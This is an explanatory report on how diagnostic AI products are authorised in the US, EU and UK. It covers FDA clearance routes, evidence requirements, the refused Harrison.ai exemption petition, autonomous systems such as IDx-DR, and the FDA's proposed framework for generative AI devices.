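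## What must a vendor prove before it may sell a diagnostic AI product?

To sell diagnostic software in the United States, a vendor usually has to show the FDA that the software is about as safe and effective as a product already on the market. For many image-reading products, it also has to show that doctors do better with the software than without it. A vendor rarely has to show that the software outperforms doctors, and almost never has to show that patients benefit.

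### The three routes

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by the controls they need, according to an FDA notice in the Federal Register (2025). Class I devices only have to follow the rules that apply to every device. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", requirements for one type of device, such as a particular performance test. Class III covers devices that sustain life or carry serious risks, when those rules are not enough. Nearly all diagnostic AI is in class II.

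The most common route to market is 510(k) clearance, in which the vendor shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the vendor can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category of device with its own rules. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

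The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices contained 1,614 authorisations from September 1995 to June 2026 (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. The FDA authorised 335 in 2025, up from 235 in 2024 and 18 in 2016. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 258 for 2025, but counts only through September.

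These totals overstate the number of diagnostic products. A new version of an old product can count as a separate authorisation, and Alshahrani estimates that the list contains 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 entries.

Because 510(k) clearance depends on equivalence, outperforming doctors by a wide margin does little to help a product get cleared. A program that finds 80% of cancers and one that finds 74% can both be cleared if each is equivalent to its predicate. The predicate may not be very advanced. Alshahrani cites earlier research that traced the predicates of many AI devices back to products with no AI.

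A De Novo grant also helps the vendor's competitors, who can use the new product as their predicate. Of the 40 De Novo grants on the list, 22 created categories in which the FDA later issued 181 clearances. A vendor that pays for the first studies of a new kind of test may therefore soon face rivals that had an easier route to market.

### Why the vendor's claim sets the evidence

The evidence a vendor needs depends on what it says the software is for. The FDA distinguishes four types of software that help radiologists interpret scans.

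| Claim | What the software does | What the vendor must mainly show |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Marks possible abnormalities on a scan | Doctors find more with its help |
| Diagnose | Scores a suspicious area that the doctor has picked out | Doctors judge such areas better with its help |
| Detect and diagnose | Finds suspicious areas and assesses them | Doctors do both better with its help |
| Triage | Alerts doctors to scans that may show something urgent | It picks out the right scans and doctors can reach them sooner |

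For all four, the vendor reports standalone performance against a reference standard. It must test enough patients to give separate results for important patient groups and for different types of scanner. The labelling states which patients the product is for, who may use it and its known limits. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that draft guidance the FDA issued in January 2025 also covers risk assessment, data management and plans to monitor for declining performance after sale.

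For the three types that detect or diagnose, the special controls call for doctors to perform better when they use the software, as the American College of Radiology (2026) notes in a letter to the FDA. Vendors usually test this in a reader study, in which several doctors interpret the same cases with and without the software. These studies are expensive, and the cost rises quickly with the number of findings the software detects. If 15 radiologists each read 300 scans twice to test a single finding, at four minutes per reading, the study takes a combined 600 hours. If the software detects 100 findings and the vendor collects 50 positive scans for each, the same radiologists would need a combined 10,000 hours to read all 5,000 scans twice. Scans often show several findings, which would lower the total, but the vendor would still struggle to collect enough scans of the rare ones.

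A vendor has good reason to make a smaller claim, which requires less evidence. Software that recognises bleeding in the brain could be sold as a triage tool, which only changes the order in which radiologists read their scans. The same software sold as a detection tool would need evidence that it improves their readings. A hospital that buys the triage version may assume it is a proven second reader, but the vendor has not had to show that.

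### How much clinical evidence vendors submit

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public FDA documents for all 903 AI devices listed by August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and were unclear for the other 180. Only 12 devices had a randomised trial, or 2.4% of those with a clinical study and 1.3% of all 903.

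The 2.4% figure is often quoted without mentioning that it covers only devices with clinical studies. Stanford HAI gives the same percentage, with the same restriction, from a separate analysis of 1,016 authorisations. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, of which 368 reported any details of a study and 6 of those reported randomised trials. These shares could be somewhat too low, since about half of the studies that Windecker and colleagues found did not state their design, although a vendor that had run a randomised trial would have good reason to mention it.

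Results for different groups of patients are also scarce. Of the 505 devices with a clinical study, 29% had results by sex and 23% by age. A hospital with mostly elderly patients usually couldn't tell from the public documents how well the software works for them.

*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed the documents for 717 radiology devices. It found clinical testing for 208 (29%), prospective testing for 33 (5%) and testing that involved a human operator for 56 (8%). Much of the radiology list consists of scanners and image-processing tools that are not intended to detect or diagnose anything, which may explain why the last figure is so low despite the requirement for better readings by doctors.

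Fewer still have evidence of clinical utility. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a primary outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The true number is probably higher, because the study found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed many that began after clearance. Stanford HAI counted 536 papers reporting prospective trials of imaging AI in 2025 alone, though many of the systems in them may not be on sale. Clearance is a poor guide to whether a product has been tested in trials, so buyers have to search for trials separately.

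### Harrison.ai's attempt to change the rules

In a petition dated 21 October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let experienced vendors skip some of these reviews for all four types of software in the table above. A vendor with a 510(k) clearance could have sold further products without a new one. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that a triage clearance would have exempted only other triage products, while a clearance for any of the other three types would have exempted products of all three. Vendors would still have had to meet the special controls and would have taken on new duties to monitor their products, disclose information and train users.

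Harrison.ai mainly argued that American patients get a reduced version of products sold elsewhere. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company describes AI that checks for more than 100 findings at once, much as a radiologist does. In the United States, it has nine clearances covering 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. In its petition, the company argued that the American process leads vendors to seek clearance for narrow tasks, and that the rules for detection and diagnosis were already similar enough for experience with one to carry over to the other. It also pointed out that the FDA had granted partial exemptions in 2018 and could do so again under existing law.

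Harrison.ai also claims that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe, Britain and the Asia-Pacific region. That figure supports the company's own case. It is compatible with Mousa's figure that 48% of radiologists use AI, since many may use it only occasionally. But regulation cannot be the only reason for low use, since American hospitals also leave many cleared products unused.

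The FDA may exempt a type of class II device from the 510(k) application if it decides that the application is not needed to ensure safety and effectiveness. Among other things, it considers whether the features that make the device safe and effective are well established, and whether users would readily notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone. If the agency does not answer a petition for exemption within 180 days, the law treats the petition as granted.

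The petition drew 48 public comments, and most opposed it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) argued that success with one product is weak evidence that the next will work, because a model for mammograms and a model for lung nodules deal with different patients, images and errors. It also warned that AI can fail silently, for example by missing a finding, and that monitoring a product after sale is too weak to replace review before it. Without that review, it said, doctors would have to trust the developer rather than the evidence.

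The American College of Radiology passed on its members' concerns about the exemption and listed conditions for granting a narrower one. One concern was that a vendor might obtain an easy clearance just to qualify, then use the exemption to sell something much more complex. Another was that the work of checking products would move to hospitals and radiology practices, which receive no payment for it. The College also wanted vendors to take part in an independent national registry that tracks how their products perform. This is a sensible safeguard, though the College runs such a registry and offered it as an example.

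The National Center for Health Research, a think tank that evaluates medical products, argued in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA should require evidence that tools that influence important decisions benefit patients, which would be a stricter standard than the existing one. It cited the early spread of mammography software as a warning.

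The FDA refused the petition in a letter on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said a past clearance may not show that a manufacturer is good at developing the cleared product, let alone future ones. Each new use can require different clinical expertise, patients and reference standards. The FDA also rejected the idea that experience with detection carries over to diagnosis. Testing whether software finds an abnormality requires different methods from testing how well it scores one that a doctor has already found.

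The agency supported this with its own records. Over several years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared in one product category, pausing the review until the vendor addressed its questions. The reasons always included problems with the methods or results of performance testing, and in many cases the vendor already had a clearance for similar software. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* instead describes the statistic as covering all applications filed, with testing the problem in most cases.

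The company thinks these holds show that the FDA's expectations need another look, while the agency thinks they show that experienced vendors still submit inadequate tests. The statistic is consistent with both views because it doesn't show what happened after the holds. The reviews protected patients if vendors corrected their software or dropped claims they could not support, but mainly caused delays if vendors mostly reformatted results or repeated sound studies.

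The FDA's point about users is harder to answer. The petition said radiologists would readily notice harmful changes by looking at the images or through routine testing, but a radiologist looking at a suspicious area on a mammogram often needs a biopsy to tell whether the software is right.

The FDA also objected that vendors would assess the risks of their own products and design their own monitoring, and that it would have no way to evaluate each plan. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, adds that the agency considered the exemption contrary to the public interest and beyond its legal power to grant. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the agency will keep exploring other approaches, including predetermined change control plans.

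### Changing a product after clearance

Developers can improve an AI model within months, but a significant change to a cleared product may require a new application. Vendors therefore tend to "lock" the version that the FDA reviewed, even if they have a better one. A predetermined change control plan lets a vendor agree with the FDA on certain changes in advance and make them later without applying again. The plan describes the changes, explains how the vendor will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks, according to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*.

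Fibresolve, software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, received such a plan with its original De Novo authorisation. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the vendor used the plan to update the product. The new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. The vendor also had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one in patient subgroups.

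The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. Vendors included plans in about 10% of the clearances granted in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. RSNA wants to make the plans mandatory and to let radiologists, as well as vendors, report problems directly to the FDA. It argues that a model that is never updated can become a risk as patients and scanners change.

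Harrison.ai welcomes the plans but says they do not solve its main problem. A plan works well for retraining a stroke detector on more scans, because the task stays the same and the old targets still apply. But a vendor that wants to expand from 13 findings to 100 has to show that the software works for each new one. The company would prefer the FDA to accept standalone tests as the main evidence, in new applications and in these plans, and to give more weight to data from other countries.

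### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a vendor needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs a diagnosis usually falls into class IIa or higher, so a notified body (an independent organisation designated to assess devices) must review it. For products that need this review, the AI Act adds requirements on data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

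In July 2026, the EU postponed those additional duties until August 2028 through Regulation 2026/1744 (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). The same law lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where the device rules already give equivalent protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform of the device rules, which was still under negotiation in late August 2026. The reform would introduce predetermined change control plans for devices and accept a wider range of evidence, including studies without peer review. It would also make the lowest-risk class, which needs no notified body, the default for medical software. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device manufacturer Philips, expect few AI products to qualify for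 that class.

Harrison.ai presents Europe as a place where patients get better access to AI, but manufacturers there complain about regulation too. Some told researchers that they had cancelled or delayed launches because of the Medical Device Regulation, and some were considering leaving the European market. Their complaints are mostly about paperwork, overlapping laws and slow reviews, whereas Harrison.ai objects to the kind of study the FDA expects. A broad product could therefore be easier to bring to market in Europe, even if the European system is slow and costly overall.

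Stricter rules may also have encouraged better evidence. Sivakumar and colleagues write that approvals of radiology AI declined in the EU as the rules changed, while the number of published studies on clinical outcomes rose. They cite a review by Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) of 173 products with a CE mark, in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. The timing does not prove that the rules caused either trend.

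Great Britain has its own device regulations and regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, but it also accepts the European CE mark, so a vendor whose product has one can usually sell there without a second full review. The EU's AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Harrison.ai says more than 40 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services, use its software.

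### What clearance leaves unproven

FDA clearance means that the agency found the vendor's evidence adequate for the product's stated use. A hospital buying the product still does not know how it will perform on the hospital's own scanners and patients, whether it is better than a rival, or whether it will improve patients' health.

It may not find out quickly if the software gets worse, either. Suppose a breast-screening centre sees 10,000 women a year, of whom 70 have cancer, and the software's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The software would then miss 21 cancers a year instead of 14. The seven extra misses could be mistaken for chance, and many would come to light only when the women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events would not capture this gradual decline because such a decline is not a reportable event.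 The American College of Radiology says that a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes the report and moves on.

Recalls are not a good measure of diagnostic errors. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied, typically a little over a year after authorisation. Only 30% of the recalled devices had reported a clinical study, compared with 57% of the others. But faulty equipment may explain the recalls better than missing studies do, because manufacturers recalled about 12% of the devices that included hardware and only 2% of those that were purely software.

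### Do the rules delay useful products?

The rules do not seem to be a serious obstacle for software that looks for one common finding and has a suitable predicate device. The FDA authorised 43% more AI devices in 2025 than in 2024, and few of the vendors needed a randomised trial. The agency also plans further guidance on AI in fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asks for views on generative AI devices.

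For software that looks for 100 findings at once, Harrison.ai's complaint is more convincing. Making a separate case for each finding is slow and expensive, and a vendor may never recover the cost of testing for a rare disease. But a delay harms patients only if detecting the missing findings would have helped them. The company says its products are in use at more than 1,000 sites and have affected 6.7 million patients, but those figures don't measure health outcomes.

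The American College of Radiology has suggested a possible compromise. If the FDA limited a product to doctors who can interpret the scans without it, the vendor might need to prove only standalone accuracy and could skip the reader study. This assumes that a qualified radiologist will accept the software's correct answers and reject its mistakes. Sivakumar and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which weaker radiologists did not necessarily improve with AI, so dropping reader studies for every product would be risky.

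Harrison.ai points out that the FDA tracks withdrawn and rejected applications but not the findings that vendors remove from a product to get it cleared. If the FDA published those removals and the changes vendors made after each hold, outside researchers could check whether its reviews mostly stopped unreliable claims or kept out findings that worked well in other countries.

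## What evidence would let an AI system work without a doctor's review?

An autonomous system is software whose output someone acts on without a doctor reviewing the case first. With most cleared products, a doctor still makes the decision and catches at least some of the software's mistakes. A vendor that wants to remove that check has to show that patients are safe without it. If it does, it can offer a product that reduces a buyer's costs instead of adding to them.

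### Why autonomy is worth more to a buyer

In an example with invented figures, a hospital pays a radiologist $240 an hour to read screening mammograms. Each takes five minutes on average, so one reading costs $20. AI software costs $5 per exam, and an autonomous version costs another $1 per exam for a doctor to check a sample of its work.

| Arrangement | Software | Radiologist | Checks | Cost per exam |
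|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | $0 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Software, then a full reading | $5 | $20 | $0 | $25 |
| Software shortens each reading by 10% | $5 | $18 | $0 | $23 |
| Software reports 60% of exams alone | $5 | $8 | $1 | $14 |

The supervised product saves money only if it shortens the average reading by more than a quarter, and a radiologist who must sign the report may not feel able to read that much faster. The autonomous product saves $6 per exam, and would still save money until the vendor raised its fee to almost $11.

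The last row overstates the saving, because the exams that software can report alone are mostly the quick ones. If those take three minutes each and the rest take eight, the average is still five, but the radiologist's time costs $12.80 per exam instead of $8, and the saving falls to $1.20. Over 10,000 exams the hospital would save $12,000, and one extra missed cancer that led to a lawsuit could cost more than that.

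The gain can be larger where no specialist is present, because a patient may need a separate appointment for the test or may never have it. The first autonomous diagnostic system was built for that situation.

### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, may cause blindness but often has no early symptoms. Doctors advise people with diabetes to have regular eye exams, but many patients never see an eye specialist. IDx-DR, which its maker Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, moves the exam to the primary care clinic. A staff member photographs both retinas, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

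Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested an autonomous diagnostic system in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at 10 American primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after a short training course. For the reference standard, a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, taken by professional photographers. The reference standard therefore still depended on expert judgement, but the experts had better images than the software received.

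The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in advance. The software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, and produced a usable result for 96.1% of patients. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target. Michael Abràmoff, who led the trial, founded the company.

The trial showed that the software was accurate enough when its intended operators used it on the kind of patients they would test. It did not compare the software with doctors, so the first autonomous diagnostic AI reached the market without any claim to outperform them. About 24% of the participants had retinopathy. At that rate, a clinic testing 1,000 people would correctly refer 209 of the 240 with the disease, miss 31, and refer 71 people unnecessarily. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so many of the 31 would have another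 chance to be diagnosed at their next annual test. A similar miss rate would be much harder to accept for a disease that kills within days.

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route, and rivals such as EyeArt followed with 510(k) clearances. A permanent billing code for autonomous retinal exams, 92229, took effect in January 2021.

Even so, use grew slowly. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports 15,097 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, from all vendors, in a database of 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023. The database does not contain every American claim, and clinics may not bill for every exam. But even ten times as many exams would be only about 60,000 a year since the code took effect, or one for every 500 or so Americans with diagnosed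 diabetes.

Fixed costs may be part of the reason. If a clinic spends $12,000 a year on the camera, software and training, each exam costs $15 if it examines 800 patients a year but $60 if it examines 200. Small clinics with no specialist nearby have the most to gain medically, but they also have the fewest patients to spread the cost across.

Patients take the test when clinics offer it. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous AI eye exam at their usual diabetes visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the exam, compared with 22% of those referred. This large benefit came from where the test took place, not from greater accuracy than a specialist's.

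### How the FDA might judge generative AI

IDx-DR takes one kind of input and gives one of a few possible answers, so one trial could test the whole task. A generative AI product, such as a chatbot that advises patients, accepts almost any question and may answer the same question differently each time. Its behaviour can also change when another company updates the underlying model.

American regulators have little experience with such products. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, identifies UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as an apparent exception. UpDoc's language model talks with the patient, but a fixed protocol governs the care and a clinician supervises.

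On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to evaluate these devices. The agency states on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to use the paper's ideas.

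The agency would first rate each function on two axes of risk. The first is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information, such as a risk score for heart disease, without recommending anything. At the next levels, it directs someone to act, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts alone. The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The examples below, which Innolitics takes from the paper, show how the axes combine.

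| What the software does | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment of a stroke |

A vendor could not lower its product's risk by adding a disclaimer. Advice to change an insulin dose is just as directive when the chatbot adds "talk to your doctor". The FDA would consider how a whole conversation might develop, because a chatbot can start with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. It is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk than those for professionals, since patients may be less able to recognise a bad answer. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would not count as safe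 either, because unnecessary emergency visits cause harm.

The two axes leave vendors with a lot to guess. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, or which generative products count as medical devices.

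### Ten benchmark elements and five kinds of clinical confirmation

The FDA calls its approach to testing "competency-based". Because nobody can test a chatbot on every possible question, the agency would test a range of skills and then confirm that the product performs well in clinical conditions. Medical boards likewise don't test doctors on every situation that might arise in practice. The approach draws partly on an AI licensing proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, the advocate of autonomous AI.

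The first stage is benchmarking, which means running large numbers of test cases outside patient care. The vendor would test the finished product as users will receive it, because a good score for the underlying model is weak evidence about the instructions and safeguards built around it. The FDA lists ten elements, and each product would need those relevant to its use and risk.

| Element | What the tests would examine |
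|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Whether it sends urgent cases for help quickly, without raising too many false alarms |
| Staying within its scope | Whether users can trick or gradually lead it into other tasks, and whether it refuses proper requests |
| Knowing its limits | Whether it is confident about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Whether it follows current guidelines and knows when a treatment is unsafe |
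| Gathering and analysing information | Whether it asks useful questions and avoids settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Working with numbers | Whether it converts units, adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, and notices implausible values |
| Communication | Whether people understand it, and whether it encourages them to trust it too much |
| Reliability | Whether answers stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded |
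| Performance across groups | Whether it works for people of different backgrounds, accents and reading levels |
| Acting through other software | Whether it plans safely, notices errors in its tools and asks a person before irreversible steps |

Vendors would fix their methods and pass marks before testing. The grader would have to be independent of both the vendor and the developer of the underlying model, even if it is itself a language model. Automated grading would make it affordable to test tens of thousands of conversations, but a grader prone to the same mistakes as the product would fail to catch them. The underlying model may have seen public benchmark questions in training, and those questions may be too easy or unlike what real patients ask.

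The second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five forms, in increasing order of rigour and patients' exposure to the product:

1. The vendor runs the product on records of real patients from the past.
2. In "shadow deployment", the product runs during live care, but its outputs are hidden from the people treating the patient.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the product.
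4. Clinicians judge its work on real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from the software.
5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The agency says confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that qualified third parties might run some of the tests or maintain the test cases. This would help small vendors most, since they could not easily assemble sets of test cases themselves.

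The choice of comparison could matter as much as the choice of study. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, the FDA suggests comparing many products either with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Suppose the median doctor agrees with the panel on 80% of cases and the software agrees on 85%. The software beats the median doctor but would fail if the FDA required 90% agreement with the panel.

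The median standard does not require software to outperform doctors either, since matching the median doctor is enough. A hospital whose doctors are better than the median could therefore replace their review with something worse. DHInsights reports that the right comparison may also depend on whether a clinician works with the product or the process is fully autonomous.

### A rash adviser and a stroke system

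The FDA has not said what each part of the grid requires, so the two hypothetical products below illustrate only one plausible reading of the paper.

The first is an app that asks about a rash, examines a photograph and recommends hydrocortisone cream if it identifies poison ivy. It directs a patient to act, but most mistakes would do little more than prolong the rash. The vendor would benchmark the app's knowledge, questioning, communication and reliability, and check its accuracy on different skin tones. The vendor could skip testing whether the app can calculate doses by weight or act through other software. For clinical confirmation, it might be enough to test the app on stored photographs with confirmed diagnoses, perhaps followed by conversations with actors playing patients. A median primary care doctor would be a sensible comparison.

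The serious mistake would be to recommend cream for a dangerous rash, so the vendor needs many examples of those. A simple approximation shows how many. If a test of *n* cases finds no serious errors, then with 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the app catches all 300 dangerous rashes in a test, its true miss rate for such rashes could still be as high as about 1%. Adding thousands of ordinary poison ivy cases to the test would not lower that figure.

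The second product reads the brain scan and medical record of a patient with a suspected stroke and starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug. The drug can prevent disability if the patient gets it within hours, but it can also cause fatal bleeding. This product would be at the top of both axes, and all ten elements would matter. For one of them, the FDA would test whether the software asks a person before taking an irreversible step. That conflicts with the product's purpose, because software that asked at the moment of treatment would no longer be fully autonomous.

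Suppose the FDA wanted confidence that the software wrongly starts treatment in fewer than one in 1,000 suspected strokes. By the same approximation, the vendor would need about 3,000 cases in shadow deployment with no such error. Twelve hospitals that each see 500 suspected strokes a year could supply them in six months. If there were a single error, the vendor would have to collect more cases. But shadow deployment could not show whether faster orders lead to better recoveries, or how hospital staff would respond to them, because nobody acts on the output. To find out, the vendor would need a prospective study, probably a randomised trial, with a person able to stop the drug.

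The cost of evidence therefore rises steeply with risk, and so does the value of replacing the doctor. A vendor may do better to start with a low-risk product even if each use earns little.

### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks at authorisation if the vendor monitors the product more thoroughly afterwards. For vendors, this is the most valuable idea in the discussion paper. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for a decline in performance.

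Innolitics, which advises vendors on FDA applications and has lobbied for this trade since 2024, argues that premarket studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. It also argues that these studies measure one version of the product on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can find problems that nobody predicted. The second argument is strongest for generative products, which may change after the study ends.

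But monitoring finds harm only after it has begun. Suppose an autonomous product handles 1,000 patients a week and its error rate rises from 1% to 2%. A clinician who reviews 50 randomly chosen cases a week would need about 800 cases, or 16 weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. By then, the product would have made about 160 extra errors. That may be acceptable for rash creams but not for stroke drugs, so it would make more sense to allow the trade by level of risk than for all generative products.

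The FDA may not go far in this direction. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the agency's device centre has in practice been reluctant to accept evidence gathered after sale in place of evidence gathered before it. Some manufacturers, meanwhile, object to requirements for evidence after sale. In comments on an earlier FDA request, AdvaMed, the device industry's trade group, opposed new monitoring requirements for all AI devices and said existing quality rules already provide robust mechanisms, according to MedTech Dive.

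A vendor's product can also change when another company updates the underlying model, and the vendor may not know. The FDA asks how vendors should detect such updates, and Innolitics suggests rerunning a standard test every night. The agency also raises the possibility of a confidential file in which a model's developer would describe its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Vendors could cite this file in their applications. Participation would be voluntary, and developers may have little reason to disclose so much.

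### Doctors and industry respond

RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments. Doctors' groups and businesses both say they want oversight proportional to risk, but disagree about who should make the final decision.

In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, with physicians overseeing any use in patient care. Some members wanted legislation, and AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted that March, proposed model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care, and to prevent the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

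The AMA has also taken a position that leaves more room for autonomy. Its statement on FDA oversight of generative AI called for rules that protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that in October the association published a framework under which AI that carries out tasks must earn clinical authority through evidence. Under that framework, a good enough trial could in principle justify removing the doctor's review, but the June policy seems to rule that out whatever the trial finds. Doctors know the risks of practice better than most vendors do, but they would also lose work to a successful autonomous product, so it matters whether the AMA says in advance what evidence it would accept.

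The main business comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Without these, the Chamber argues, two vendors might describe similar products differently, and a small change in wording could bring a much larger regulatory burden. The Chamber also asks the FDA not to treat a product as riskier simply because patients use it. In its view, a tool that collects information for a later appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

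The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency". It would rather the FDA test each product on defined tasks, no broader than its intended use, than imply that it has a doctor's general ability. Opponents of AI licences in the AMA also object to treating software like a doctor, but because they want to keep the doctor's role for people. Testing by task would suit a vendor with one narrow product, but it would be less convincing for a chatbot that patients will ask about everything.

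Provider groups also urged the FDA to hold developers accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is hard to dispute for an autonomous product, since no doctor sees the case in time to prevent an error. But it would shift a cost from hospitals to the vendor, whose fee would have to cover it.

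Formal rules may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. Individual decisions shaped policy in the meantime, and the same could happen with autonomous generative products.

### Live tests in Europe and Utah

Vendors have not waited for the FDA. In September 2026, the German company Vara received European certification for software that can report normal screening mammograms without a radiologist's review (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). Radiologists still read the exams that the software does not classify as normal. The certification lets Vara sell the product for this use in 32 countries, but a national screening programme may still require radiologists to read every exam.

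This use is close to the last row of the cost table, and its main risk is a cancer in an exam that nobody reads. To be confident that fewer than one in 5,000 exams reported as normal contains a cancer that a radiologist would have found, a programme would need about 15,000 such exams with none. It would have to wait for later diagnoses or have radiologists read all of those exams. Vara monitors the software with ATMON, which tracks its performance against preset accuracy thresholds. But a vendor learns less about what its software missed as radiologists read fewer normal exams. A programme could keep sending a random sample of these exams to radiologists to help find missed cancers.

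Utah is testing autonomous prescribing by AI. The state had already let Doctronic use AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026, a second pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and physician review loosens in three stages (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

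| Patients | Physician's review | Highest plausible rate of serious error at the end of the stage, if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The rates in the last column come from the same approximation as before. They suit this product fairly well because a wrong acne cream rarely does lasting damage, and the patient can stop using it. Five hundred patients would be far too few for a drug that could kill one person in a thousand, so other states should not copy these numbers for riskier treatments.

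The pilot's weak point may be the first stage, because a physician who sees the AI's choice before approving it may accept a prescription they would not have written, which would make the error count too low. Utah could test for this by asking physicians to write their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

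## What do clinicians and screening programmes ask for beyond regulatory clearance?

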